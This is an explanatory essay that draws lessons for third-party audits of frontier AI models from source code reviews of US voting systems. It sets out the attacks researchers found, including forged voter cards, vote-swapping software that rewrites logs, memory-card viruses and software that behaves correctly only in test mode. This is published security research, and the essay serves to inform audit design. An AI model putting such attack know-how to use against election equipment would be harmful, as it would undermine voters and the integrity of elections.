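# What Source Code Reviews of Voting Systems Teach About Third-Party Audits of AI Models

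## How voting systems are approved and how AI models are audited

A voting system is the set of machines and programs that election officials use to lay out ballots, record votes and count them. In the United States, private companies make these systems, and a public authority approves each one before voters use it, usually based on a laboratory's test report. Since 2003, computer scientists from outside the approval process have examined approved systems and found serious flaws. Companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to let outside organisations test their products, on terms that vary by company. More than twenty years of voting reviews show what outside experts learn when a private company has to open its product to them, and how much their findings depend on what they get to see.

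### The path of a vote

Some of the clearest descriptions of these systems come from California's 2007 "Top-to-Bottom Review" by University of California teams. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) traces one vendor's equipment from the election office to the polling place and back. County staff began by entering the offices, candidates and precincts and designing the ballots in WinEDS, a database program on their office computers. WinEDS then produced ballot definitions, the files that determine what each machine displays or scans for and which choice belongs to which candidate.

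For touchscreen voting, WinEDS wrote the ballot definition to a memory cartridge for each machine. Staff loaded the cartridge at the county warehouse, ran test votes to check the totals, and shipped the machine to the polling place. On election day, a poll worker activated a smartcard for each voter. The voter put the card in the machine, chose candidates on the screen, and checked the choices on a paper printout. The machine then stored the vote on the cartridge and in its internal memory. After the polls closed, poll workers sent the cartridges back to the election office, where WinEDS read them one at a time and added up the results.

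Voters in other precincts marked a paper ballot and fed it into a scanner on top of the ballot box. The scanner kept numbered counters on a removable memory pack. In the reviewers' example, the ballot definition places Abraham Lincoln third in the second column, and a mark in that spot adds one to counter 15. WinEDS later looks up counter 15 and credits the total to Lincoln. An error in that lookup would give one candidate's votes to another even if the scanner had read every ballot correctly. Some counties did not use precinct scanners and ran all their paper ballots through a high-speed machine at the election office.

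*Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007) describes much the same arrangement at another vendor, with GEMS as the central program. Counties with Diebold equipment could also send in results by modem.

On Sequoia's precinct scanner, the removable memory pack that stored the vote totals also held the program that scanned and counted the ballots. Vendors call such embedded programs "firmware", which suggests something fixed, but Blaze and colleagues point out that most of it was ordinary software that other programs could overwrite. The whole Sequoia system had more than 800,000 lines of source code, the form in which people write programs. The build environment is the set of tools and settings used to translate source code into a binary, the form the machine runs.

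### From vendor to polling place

Approval of a voting system starts with a written standard. The Federal Election Commission issued the first national standard in 1990 and revised it in 2002. That year Congress also passed the Help America Vote Act, which set up the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to write new guidelines, accredit test laboratories and certify systems. The EAC's *Testimony before the U.S. House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2007) describes how the EAC took over from an earlier arrangement that was voluntary and private.

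Under that arrangement, a vendor hired its own laboratory, known as an Independent Testing Authority (ITA). Diebold hired Wyle to test the hardware and firmware, and CIBER to examine the remaining software and the documentation. The standard required functional tests, environmental tests and a source code review, so the laboratories had the code. Their reports went to the National Association of State Election Directors (NASED), a private body that accredited the laboratories and for more than a decade also certified the systems, which it called "qualifying" them. NASED stopped this work in July 2006, four months before a general election. The EAC set up a temporary programme for urgent modifications and began full certification on 1 January 2007.

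The federal part of the chain now runs as follows:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, assesses a laboratory and recommends it to the EAC. The EAC then accredits it as a Voting System Test Laboratory (VSTL).
2. The manufacturer registers with the EAC and applies for certification of a particular system.
3. An accredited laboratory tests the system against the guidelines and reports to the EAC.
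4. The EAC's technical reviewers check the report and make a recommendation, and its executive director decides.

According to the EAC's *VSTL Program Manual Version 3.0*, laboratories are reviewed again one year after accreditation and every two years after that. The commission has since adopted a newer edition of the manual (*Tally Vote Package Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1*, 2026). The guidelines have been at version 2.0 since February 2021.

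States carry out the last step, and many require federal certification first. California did in 2007, and its own examination cost the vendor another $350,000 to $375,000. Today the California Secretary of State puts each new system through a full source code review, break-in attempts, a high-volume test under election-like conditions and a public hearing. Certification applies to a whole system, with exact versions of its components. Hoke and Kettyle explain that under the 2002 standard, a vendor that changed one component had to have the entire system retested, because a change in one part can disrupt another.

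The systems in the California review had come through the older version of this chain, the one that ended with NASED and the state.

### Reading the code, attacking the machines, checking the documents

According to the California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen’s Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007), the state's reviewers worked in separate teams with different methods. In the source code reviews, experts read the program itself, looking mainly for weaknesses that would let someone change votes, results or audit logs, or stop people from voting. Nobody reads a large system from end to end. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a trained engineer reads roughly 100 lines an hour, so reading Sequoia's code would take some 8,000 hours. They picked out the parts that mattered most for security, treated "this system is secure from tampering" as a hypothesis,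 and looked for evidence for or against it. Once they had strong evidence of one kind of weakness, they moved on to another part, so their list is only a sample of the flaws.

Such a search needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack the system or cause it to fail, what access they would have, and what the system must withstand. The Sequoia team's model covered outsiders, voters, poll workers, election officials, and the vendor's employees.

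In red-team testing, the testers act as attackers and try whatever might work against the equipment. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) says that California's teams were to try to compromise each voting system without assuming that any county procedure would stop them. A successful attack under those terms exposes a weakness in the technology. The red teams did not test whether the same attack would get past a particular county's locks, seals and staff.

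Document reviewers read the manuals, the laboratories' reports and the results of earlier state tests. Hoke and Kettyle had to judge whether the laboratory reports supported the decision to approve the Diebold system, and whether a conscientious local official could run an election properly using the manuals. The teams also shared leads, so reviewers could check the code for a flaw suspected during an attack on the machine, and testers could try to exploit a flaw suspected from the code. Another team tested whether voters with disabilities could use the machines.

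In certification testing, a laboratory checks whether a voting system meets a list of requirements, while the California teams were free to look for anything that might go wrong.

### What an AI auditor can see

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model at the cutting edge of capability, typically a large language model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the frontier to systems no more than a year behind the best. The model is only one part of a product such as a chatbot, which also includes an interface, safety filters and instructions from the company. The same model can be used in many products.

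A model contains weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training. During training, a computer shows the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the gap, repeating this many times. When a user sends a question, the computer converts the text to numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. The intermediate values, called activations, are computed anew for each question, while the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again. The last layer gives a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software turns these scores into probabilities, uses them to pick a token, and repeats the process for the next one.

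How much of this an auditor can reach depends on the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access under three familiar labels. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, sometimes including the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities, or the right to fine-tune the model (train it further on the auditor's own examples). An auditor who sees the probabilities can read off how likely an answer is, while a black-box auditor has to estimate this by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

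A weight-level audit relies on white-box access, which lets the auditor see all the model's activations and gradients. Gradients show how a small change in each weight would change the result. White-box access allows methods that are impossible with the other kinds of access. The developer need not hand over a copy of the weights, because the auditor can work on the developer's premises or through a programming interface (API) that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. "API audit" is therefore an ambiguous term, but it usually means a black-box audit, in which the interface returns only outputs, or a grey-box audit, in which it also returns extras such as token probabilities.

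Auditors need some information from outside the model. Charnock and colleagues list training data, deployment settings, the company's own test results and transcripts, and details of its safeguards. For example, a model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because the company's standing instructions forbid the answer, and an auditor who cannot see those instructions may not be able to tell which. Brundage and colleagues would add governance records, figures on how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. They reason that harm can come from a company's practices and from models it uses only internally.

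In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues combined model access, information and time into three proposed access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training, written reasoning, and filters that the auditor can switch off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, the company's assertions about its own tests, an outline of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
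| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Adds non-public tool settings and a detailed account of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines, and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that hinge on the audit |

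The levels are meant to specify what counts as "appropriate" access, a term that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses but does not define. Even AL1 requires more access than many auditors have had. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had the model for about a week. Papers have also begun to use the labels differently. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but place the model's raw written reasoning and its standing instructions at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues place both at AL1. A company that advertises an "AL1 audit" would therefore still have to list what the auditor saw.

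### Code and weights

People write source code so that other people can read it, with named parts, an order that a reader can follow, and comments in plain English. This let Blaze and colleagues point to places where Sequoia's software did not do what its comments described. A model's weights are numbers, none of which anyone chose to mean anything, and they come with no statement of purpose for an auditor to check them against. Ordinary code trains the model, runs it and filters its answers, and a reviewer could read that code much as the California teams read voting software. But the model's behaviour comes mainly from the weights, so auditors have to learn about it by experiment.

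Brundage and colleagues compare AI with consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. The comparison with voting machines is an inference, based on the similar position of outsiders in both cases. Private companies make the products and keep their internals secret, a failure could cause widespread harm, and buyers cannot check the products themselves. Hoke and Kettyle write that when Diebold's system won approval, virtually nobody except the test laboratories had been in a position to evaluate such systems.

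## What independent reviews of voting systems found

Outsiders first got to read Diebold's source code when an archive of the software for its AccuVote-TS touchscreen machine leaked onto the Internet. The writer Bev Harris drew attention to the archive. Aviel Rubin of Johns Hopkins University assigned two doctoral students to examine the files, and Dan Wallach of Rice University joined them. *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield et al., 2004) describes what the four found in the roughly 50,000 lines of code that ran the machine. They had released a first version in July 2003, which no state or vendor had requested.

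"Analysis of an Electronic Voting System", a review of the source code for a Diebold voting machine, showed that a voter could program a smartcard at home that the machine would accept as genuine, and use it to cast many ballots without leaving a trace. A voter with a forged card could also look at partial results or end the election early. When the machine sent its results to the election office, neither end checked the other's identity, so someone in between could change the numbers.

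The researchers did not have the code for GEMS, Diebold's central counting program. According to InternetNews' *Researchers Call Electronic Voting System Flawed*, they also had not verified that Diebold had ever used the leaked code. Maryland then hired two firms, SAIC and RABA, to review the AccuVote-TS, and Ohio hired a third, Compuware. Many of the same flaws turned up in newer versions, including machines that Maryland had just bought. In a mock election, RABA's testers rearranged the ballot so that votes for one candidate went to another.

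Three years later, Feldman, Halderman and Felten at Princeton studied an actual machine in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine*. Their AccuVote-TS came from a private party and ran a software version that NASED had certified. In November 2006, counties with over 10% of the country's registered voters used this model or its newer relative. The group wrote a program that moved votes from one candidate to another without changing the total, so a poll worker who compared the total with the sign-in sheet would notice nothing. The program also changed the machine's logs and counters to match.

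Anyone alone with the machine for about a minute could install the program. A locked door covered the card slot, but one member of the group could pick the lock in under ten seconds. The same key opened every machine by default, and shops sold it for use with office furniture and hotel minibars. Feldman and colleagues wrote that they studied Diebold's machine because they had one, and that they expected similar problems in other vendors' touchscreens.

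### Three state reviews in 2007

California Secretary of State Debra Bowen commissioned the University of California to examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, and 42 researchers took part, according to Blaze (2007), in *California voting systems code review now released*. The red teams compromised all three systems, and the code reviewers found serious weaknesses in each.

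Some of the mistakes take no training to understand. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* mentions that one of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". Sequoia invented its own password encryption, which left the password readable and added a few characters to the end. In some places Hart used no encryption. Blaze, who led the team on Sequoia's code, was struck by the "utter banality" of most of the flaws and wrote that finding them was disturbingly easy. Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review* quotes Felten, one of the Princeton authors, on how often the three companies had made the same mistakes, which one careless vendor would not explain.

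Florida set a narrower task in May 2007, when its Department of State asked a laboratory at Florida State University whether Diebold had fixed the flaws that earlier researchers had published. In *Software Review and Security Analysis of the Diebold Voting Machine Software*, Gardner, Yasinsac and colleagues (2007) looked for 126 reported flaws in the versions that Diebold had submitted for certification. Diebold had fixed many of them, but significant ones remained. On the ballot scanner, someone who inserted an unofficial memory card before voting began could swap two candidates' votes. The team carried out this attack in the laboratory, despite new protections that Diebold had apparently added against such attacks. On the touchscreen machine, an attacker could still make cards that allowed extra ballots to be cast, and officials could not identify those ballots afterwards.

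Gardner and colleagues warned that their findings leaned negative because their job was to concentrate on incomplete repairs. Their review was also less separate from the approval process than the others, because Florida had ordered it as part of certification and two of the ten investigators worked for the state's Division of Elections.

Ohio's review, Project EVEREST, was the broadest of the three. Secretary of State Jennifer Brunner wanted an assessment of every voting system in the state (*Project EVEREST*, 2007). The vendors were Premier (Diebold's renamed election business), Hart and Election Systems & Software (ES&S). Researchers from Pennsylvania State University, the University of Pennsylvania and a small company called WebWise Security had access to both the machines and the source code. The WebWise team, which had already attacked Sequoia's machines for California, attacked those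 of ES&S for Ohio (Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues, 2008). A security company, MicroSolved, tried to break into the systems without source code. SysTest, a federally accredited test laboratory, tested performance and looked at how counties ran the equipment.

Project EVEREST (2007), the academic teams' joint statement, reported failures in almost every device and piece of software they investigated, and almost no effective protection against insiders such as poll workers and election officials. Brunner had hoped that one system might prove better than the rest, but said, "It was worse than I anticipated" (quoted in Driehaus, 2007, *Ohio Elections Official Calls Machines Flawed*).

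*Systemic Issues in the Hart InterCivic and Premier Voting Systems* describes a review by Butler, Enck and colleagues on the Pennsylvania State team, who had more than 690,000 lines of code from the two vendors. They first confirmed flaws that earlier reviewers had reported, which taught them how the systems worked, and then looked for new ones. They reported a flaw only after a team member who had not discovered it confirmed it independently. In nine weeks they found 27 new vulnerabilities in Hart's system and doubled the number publicly known in Premier's, even though several teams had already studied Premier's equipment. They were still finding flaws at an increasing rate when time ran out. Part of the increase may be because reviewers work faster as they get to know a system, but nothing suggests that the team had found nearly all the flaws.

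### The kinds of flaw

Many of the flaws concerned the memory cards that carry votes from the polling place to the election office. Sequoia's software had no effective check for changes made in transit. Blaze and colleagues found that a poll worker returning a cartridge could change the votes on it and, in some cases, add invented results for other precincts.

Software updates had a similar weakness. A phone normally checks an update's digital signature before installing it, to confirm that it came from the manufacturer. Several voting devices lacked this check, which is called authentication. According to Wagner, a Hart polling-place machine would overwrite its own software on instructions from the county's computer without checking that the instructions were genuine. Butler and colleagues loaded their own program onto Premier's device for activating voters' cards. The original version required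 a supervisor's card to switch it on, but theirs accepted any card.

Even where vendors used encryption, they often handled the keys badly. A cryptographic key is a secret number that a computer uses to scramble data or prove that it is genuine. Sequoia built its keys permanently into its products and apparently used the same ones in all the hardware it shipped. A person with temporary access to a machine in another state could therefore extract the keys that protected elections in every California county with Sequoia equipment. Hart used one key per county and stored it in every polling-place device. Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* that an attacker who broke into one device could forge results for any device in the county.

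If someone tampered with an election, officials would look for evidence in the audit logs, where the software records what happened and when. Hart's counting program lets an operator change vote totals by hand and logs the change. Butler and colleagues could delete that log entry or replace it with one for a harmless action. They could also edit or erase the logs on the Premier server that prepared memory cards for the touchscreens. After a deletion, the server started a new log without raising an alarm.

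Hart's system also contained undocumented functions. A hidden setting in its ballot-printing program turned on "Autovote", a feature that printed ballots with the choices already filled in. These ballots carried the word "Autovote", but the team found a way to remove it. They then ran one election with ordinary ballots and another with Autovote ballots, and saw no difference in the scanner's printout, logs or vote records. Another function let an outside device imitate the buttons on Hart's voting machine. In a little over two hours, the team wrote about 200 lines of code that used this function to cast a vote every 20 to 30 seconds, and the logs showed nothing suspicious.

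Some flaws threatened the secret ballot. Diebold's touchscreen stored votes in the order people cast them, with a timestamp on each. Premier's electronic poll book, which poll workers use to look up voters, recorded the order people arrived. An insider with an arrival list and the ordered votes could work out how particular people had probably voted, and use that to pressure them or pay them for their votes.

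### How one machine could infect a county

Election equipment rarely connects to the Internet, which seems to limit an attacker to one machine at a time. But a virus can travel on the memory cards. Wagner sets out the route through Diebold's system:

1. An attacker writes malicious data onto one memory card.
2. On election night, staff load the card into the county's central computers. The program that reads it does not check properly that the data fits the space set aside for it. The excess spills into other parts of the computer's memory, and a skilled attacker can use this to make the computer run malicious code.
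3. Before the next election, the infected computers prepare new cards for the whole county and put the malicious code on all of them.
4. Staff insert the cards, and the code infects every polling-place machine.

Malicious software could spread through Hart's equipment by cable. After an election, staff connected each polling-place machine to a county computer, where a program backed up the machine's records and checked its software. An infected machine could take control of that computer, and the program would then install malicious software on every machine that staff connected later. Wagner concluded that one person with no special access could infect every machine in a county.

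The evidence for these routes is uneven. Inguva and colleagues tested parts of the attack on Hart's system but did not have time to run it from start to finish. The Princeton group had already built a working virus for Diebold's older touchscreen. In the laboratory, it spread between machines and cards and installed the vote-stealing program on each machine it infected.

Feldman and colleagues also showed how hard it would be to remove a virus from the machines. Diebold delivered software updates on memory cards, and a program already on the machine installed them. A virus that had replaced this program could fake the installation and copy itself to the technician's card, which would then infect each machine he updated next. The only sure remedy was to open every machine and restart it from a separate chip.

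### Flaws that came back

Before the state reviews, the security researcher Harri Hursti had reported that Diebold's touchscreens would accept replacement software from a memory card without checking where it came from. Hursti later joined the Pennsylvania State team, which found the same flaw in the ExpressPoll, a newer electronic poll book that earlier reviewers had not examined. Butler and colleagues write that this flaw "exactly mirrors" the one Hursti had reported. They confirmed that the ExpressPoll accepted such files but did not complete the replacement, because they lacked most of its code and might have destroyed the device.

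The ExpressPoll holds the list of eligible voters and activates their cards, but does not count votes. An attacker who controlled it could therefore add people to the list or turn away eligible voters. The team found significant security failures in every device it was the first to examine.

Florida's reviewers found that in many cases Diebold had apparently tried to repair a known flaw and introduced a new one. Blaze thought that such repairs would never be enough. The systems relied on equipment spread across hundreds of places and on cards that many people handled, so almost any bug could affect security. No review can find every bug, and he argued that the vendors needed to redesign the systems so that security did not depend on finding them all.

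### The vendors' objection

The vendors responded at a public hearing in Sacramento on 30 July 2007, after California had released the red-team reports but before it released the source code reports. Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) called the review an "unrealistic worst case scenario evaluation" by experts who had unfettered access to the machines and software for several weeks. The company compared it to robbing a bank after someone has removed the front door, the guard, the tellers and the alarm. It said that real counties had seals, cameras, paper records and post-election audits, and that none of the attacks could succeed with these in place. Sequoia would have preferred the testers to attack a mock county that followed its normal procedures.

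Sequoia also responded to the finding about fixed keys, saying that the standard in force allowed them. The red team had shown that software could detect whether a machine was in test mode or in a real election, and so could work correctly only during tests. Sequoia replied that California already dealt with this through parallel testing, in which officials test machines on election day under real voting conditions.

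Hart InterCivic (2007) likewise complained that the testers had ignored procedures. Its system kept three copies of each vote record in separate places, and an attacker would have to change all three as well as the paper record. Harmon's *E-voting machine vendors, election officials slam review* (2007) reported that election officials at the hearing joined the vendors in criticising the review. When Ohio's results came out in December, ES&S replied that its 35 years in elections had shown its technology to be "accurate, reliable and secure". Techdirt's *Ohio Finds All E-Voting Machines In The State Had Serious Flaws* (2007) pointed out that this reply answered none of the specific criticisms.

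The vendors objected correctly that California had not measured how likely an attack was in a real county, and Blaze and colleagues acknowledged this. The researchers had good answers to the rest of the objection.

On access, the vendors conflated developing an attack with carrying it out. Gardner and colleagues point out that the people who carry out an attack often need far less skill than the person who develops it. The weeks in the laboratory correspond to development, which a criminal could do on any similar machine. The Princeton group had shown that private buyers could get one. The attack itself might take a minute, and Feldman and colleagues add that poll workers often had much longer, because many counties sent machines home with them the night before an election.

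Blaze and colleagues suspected that Sequoia had designed its seals and procedures assuming that its software was much more secure than it was. Butler and colleagues broke three seals when they opened a Hart scanner. The broken seals would have exposed them, but a poll worker might break seals on purpose to cast doubt on a result. On Premier's touchscreen, they made a printed record unreadable without disturbing any seal, which matters because the vendors relied so much on paper. Blaze replied that the red teams got in because the machines' built-in security features did not work, not because the teams had cheated.

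Ohio designed its review to try to meet the objection. The academic teams had the code and the machines at the same time, so they could find a weakness in the software and then demonstrate it on the equipment. Butler and colleagues recommend that future reviewers do the same to answer complaints about "real-world conditions". Brunner also asked twelve county election officials, six from each major party, to review the findings. They generally thought that many of the attacks were unlikely to happen regularly in real life. Brunner accepted this but found it disconcerting that the systems had no safeguards against the attacks.

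The reviews showed what an attacker could do, but they did not show that anyone had altered an election. The machines' own records could not have settled whether anyone had, because the Princeton group's program rewrote the logs so that, in the group's view, even a careful forensic examination of them would have found nothing wrong.

### What California and Ohio did

Bowen had until 3 August 2007 to change the rules for the following year's elections. That day she withdrew approval from the Diebold, Hart and Sequoia systems and immediately reapproved them with conditions. Government Technology explains that this put all the rules for each system into a single document. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens for early voting, but on election day they could use only one per polling place, to serve voters with disabilities. They could keep using Hart's machines for all voters, according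 to SC Media's *California decertifies four e-voting companies*. Bowen also required stricter security and more post-election auditing for all three vendors' systems. The decision most affected 21 of the state's 58 counties.

ES&S did not agree to take part until 25 June, too late for the researchers to test its InkaVote Plus system, and Bowen also withdrew approval of that system. Her office published separate source code and red-team reports on it in October and approved it with conditions in January 2008.

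Brunner proposed going further, but she needed the legislature's help. In her report of 14 December 2007, she wrote that every system in Ohio had "significant and serious risks to voting integrity". She recommended that the state stop counting votes at polling places, on touchscreens or precinct scanners. Voters would mark paper ballots, and counties would count them on scanners at a central location. Voters with disabilities could use a machine that marked the paper ballot for them but did not count it. Her main reason was that memory cards and other devices moved between polling places and the central server, and each was a way into the system.

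Brunner hoped to have this in place for the November 2008 presidential election if the money arrived by mid-April. Of Ohio's 88 counties, 58 voted on touchscreens, and she thought it would be extremely difficult for all of them to switch before the March primary. She asked them to offer a paper ballot in the primary to any voter who preferred one. Some of the twelve officials were unenthusiastic about giving up touchscreens, but all said they would help if the governor and the legislature agreed to the plan.

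## What access the voting reviewers had, and what source code added

A vendor that wanted to stay in California could delay the state's source code review but not avoid it. Bowen asked eight vendors to submit their source code, and only three did so in time, according to Nextgov's *Studies find coding flaws persist*. Four of the other five did not plan to have any systems in use in California after 1 January 2008, so they probably lost little there by staying out. The fifth, apparently ES&S, intended to take part but missed the deadline, and lost its approval until the state had examined its system separately.

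### Six weeks with Sequoia's code

Blaze and colleagues began work on Sequoia's system on 31 May 2007 but did not receive the code until 7 June. They delivered their report on 20 July and destroyed all the proprietary material. The team of eight therefore had a little over six weeks to review more than 800,000 lines of code in at least eight programming languages.

The reviewers read the code in a secure room on the Berkeley campus, with a monitored alarm and locks that the building's master keys did not open. Once the review began, nobody outside the project could enter, including cleaners. The state supplied the computers, which formed a small network with no connection to the Internet. Whenever the reviewers left the room empty, they locked the drives holding the code in a safe.

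The code reviewers had much less access to the equipment. The voting machines and the computers running WinEDS, Sequoia's central program, were in Sacramento, where the red team used them most of the time. The reviewers also lacked a full build environment, so they could not compile the whole system and test changes to it. They could not check that the code matched the programs on the machines either. The state gave them the operators' manuals but told them that county practices were outside the review's scope.

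The team could therefore read the program but rarely run it. For example, its members concluded that a corrupted cartridge might damage WinEDS when county staff loaded it. With the equipment, they could have made such a cartridge and tried it.

### More code than anyone could read

At the team's estimated rate of 100 lines an hour, reading Sequoia's code once would take 8,000 hours. Eight people working 40-hour weeks for six weeks have 1,920 hours, enough to read about 192,000 lines, or 24% of the code, if they do nothing else. Blaze and colleagues wrote that reading all of it would have taken them over a year. Their estimated rate implies 25 weeks, though they add that few programmers can read code for hours on end.

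Blaze and colleagues thought that a manual review that found half of all the problems would be doing very well by industry standards, because a reviewer can overlook a mistake just as the programmer did. They also used Fortify, a static analysis tool, which searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Such tools could not replace manual review, because they raise many false alarms, catch only a small part of the errors that matter for security, and do not work with every programming language. Butler and colleagues used Fortify in Ohio and got more warnings than they could check.

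The Sequoia team tested the claim that the system was secure and did not try to list every bug, because it needed a question that a partial reading could answer. One good example is enough to show that someone could tamper with a system, while showing that it has no serious flaws would require reviewers to examine all of it and miss nothing. The team also reasoned that it makes little difference whether an attacker can choose among three or thirty versions of an attack if they all do the same damage.

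A review of this kind can firmly establish that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure. Its report is also a poor guide to repairs, because a vendor could fix every flaw listed and still have the flaws that the reviewers had no time to find.

Blaze and colleagues warned that their method was particularly unlikely to find back doors, hidden ways into a system planted by a malicious programmer. Most of the flaws they found looked like carelessness, and nobody had tried to hide them. Someone planting a back door could put it in code that reviewers would probably skip, or make it look like an ordinary mistake. The team's threat model included the vendor's own employees, but six weeks of selective reading offered little protection against a skilled insider.

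Vendors could make reviews easier by writing less code. Ka-Ping Yee, a member of the Sequoia team, wrote a voting program called Pvote in only 460 lines. A reviewer working at the same rate could read it in under five hours, though it does far less than Sequoia's whole system. By the team's rule of thumb, a good reviewer might still miss half the mistakes in it.

### What Ohio's reviewers learned about access

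Ohio's academic teams, one of them led by Blaze, worked from 1 October to 7 December 2007, mostly at their own institutions. *EVEREST*, their final report (McDaniel, Butler and colleagues, 2007), reports that the teams had source code, software and equipment for most of the voting systems used in the state.

Butler and colleagues, who studied the Hart and Premier systems, lost a lot of time at the start to contract negotiations and legal questions. They expected future reviewers to have the same trouble and advised them to use the wait to study earlier reviews. They also recommended training from the vendors. Their team had attended a day-long session on each company's system before seeing any code.

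Butler and colleagues also lost time because earlier reviewers had described flaws publicly but often put the details needed to find them in private appendices. The team received some of the appendices on Premier's system in the last days of the study, too late to be of much use, and none on Hart's. They sometimes spent many hours searching dozens of files for a minor detail they needed to confirm a known flaw. They recommended that future teams get all earlier reports, including the private appendices, at the start, under nondisclosure agreements. For each flaw they found themselves, they recorded enough detail, such as file names and line numbers, for someone else to repeat the work.

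Unlike the Sequoia team, McDaniel and colleagues had the machines while they read the code. They could build their own tools for the ES&S equipment, including one that read and changed the devices poll workers used to activate the touchscreens. They list eleven successful attack scenarios against ES&S and a twelfth that they call only potential. Reviewers with only the code cannot easily make this distinction, because they cannot try the attacks.

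The Ohio reviewers also had too little time to read all the code. The Pennsylvania State team had six members and nine weeks to review about 690,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour each, they could have read at most 31% of the code.

### Testing Hart's system without the code

Hart's system provides the most direct comparison between testing with and without source code, since both MicroSolved and the Pennsylvania State team examined it. MicroSolved's *Hart System Executive Summary Report* dates those tests to 20–30 November 2007.

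| | MicroSolved | Academic team studying Hart |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | Nine weeks, shared with Premier's system |
| Source code | None | More than 360,000 lines |
| Machines | Unrestricted use at a site provided by the state | Use of the machines alongside the code |
| Preparation | Basic training, similar to a poll worker's, and public information | A day-long session with Hart, and earlier reviews |

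MicroSolved reported three main weaknesses. Hart had not followed common industry practice, and its system had poor passwords, weak settings and flaws the industry had known about for years. Hart also had not properly encrypted election data, so someone who reached the memory cards, the local network or the central database could change votes. The third weakness was the state's, and reviewers could not have found it in source code. Ohio's 88 county election boards had no common security rules, and many were short of staff and money.

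In 11 days and without source code, MicroSolved's testers found some of the same broad weaknesses in Hart's product as McDaniel and colleagues' academic team, which had the code. The academic team listed unencrypted databases and badly protected passwords. It also found that the codes Hart's system issued to voters were not random, and MicroSolved recommended making them random to make ballot stuffing harder.

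Other items on the academic team's list would be hard to discover without the source code. One of Hart's polling-place devices checked software versions, but the check could never fail. To a tester using the correct version, it would look like a working check. Hart's software could also quietly write secret keys to a debugging file. A tester might stumble on either problem, but a reviewer with the code has a much better idea of where to look.

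The team could have made many of its new findings on Hart without source code. The reviewers reported that someone could disable a printer by cutting its wires, and that a voter could pull a cast paper ballot back out of the ballot box. The key to Premier's ballot box also opened Hart's.

Source code helped most with claims about a whole system. Testing can show that a particular attack works, but Blaze and colleagues used the code to report that every mechanism in Sequoia's software for sending results or installing updates lacked reliable protection against tampering. Without the code, they would have had to find and attack each mechanism, and they could not have been sure they had found them all.

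Ohio's comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the academic team had far more time, could build on California's published findings about Hart, and used different methods. The reports are also not directly comparable, because MicroSolved left the technical details to two further reports for the state. A fair test would give similar teams the same time, machines and background material, and give the code to only some of them. The evidence from Ohio suggests that having the code helps, but it doesn't show how much.

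Keeping code from reviewers also does little to stop criminals. Blaze and colleagues thought a sophisticated attacker could probably match or exceed their attacks without open access to the source code. Such an attacker might have much more time and money than the reviewers, and needs to find only one flaw that works.

### The Voatz app from outside

Two teams examined the Voatz voting app in early 2020, one without source code and one with it. The app, made by a private company in Boston, let people vote on their phones. West Virginia offered it to some voters in 2018, mainly military personnel overseas. The company said it stored votes on a blockchain, a record held on several computers and designed so that nobody can change old entries unnoticed, but it published few technical details.

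Three MIT researchers, Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, carried out the outside review and reported it in *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*. They downloaded the Android app from Google's store and reverse-engineered it, working out from the binary how it functioned. They did not connect to Voatz's servers, because attacking a live election system would have raised legal and ethical problems. When a University of Michigan researcher analysed the app in 2018, Voatz reported the incident to the authorities, and the FBI investigated. The MIT group therefore wrote a substitute server of about 1,200 lines and changed the app's behaviour just enough to make it connect to that server.

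The researchers found that someone in control of a voter's phone could turn off the Voatz app's protection against malicious software, see the vote and change it. Someone watching the network might be able to work out a vote from the size of the encrypted message. The researchers could not see what happened on Voatz's servers. Their diagram of the system used dashed lines for connections that they believed existed but had not observed. For the parts they could not see, they made assumptions that favoured Voatz, and argued that their attacks would still work.

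Voatz replied that the app the researchers had studied was at least 27 versions old, and accused them of having "fabricated an imagined version of the Voatz servers".

### The Voatz app with source code

When Voatz made these objections, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits were already reading its code. Voatz had hired them jointly with Tusk Philanthropies, which had helped pay for elections that used the app. In *Voatz Security Assessment Volume I of II*, Edwards, Smith and colleagues (2020) could therefore check what the MIT group could only infer.

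The engineers found no change to the Voatz app since the version MIT studied that substantially affected the MIT group's claims. They confirmed five of the six claims outright. The sixth concerned the size of the encrypted messages. Voatz said it had fixed this problem by padding the messages, but the engineers could not find the padding in the app code they had received.

The MIT group had suspected, without proof, that anyone who controlled Voatz's main server could change, expose or discard votes. The source code confirmed this. To change a vote already cast, an attacker would also need control of the blockchain, but its login details were on the same server.

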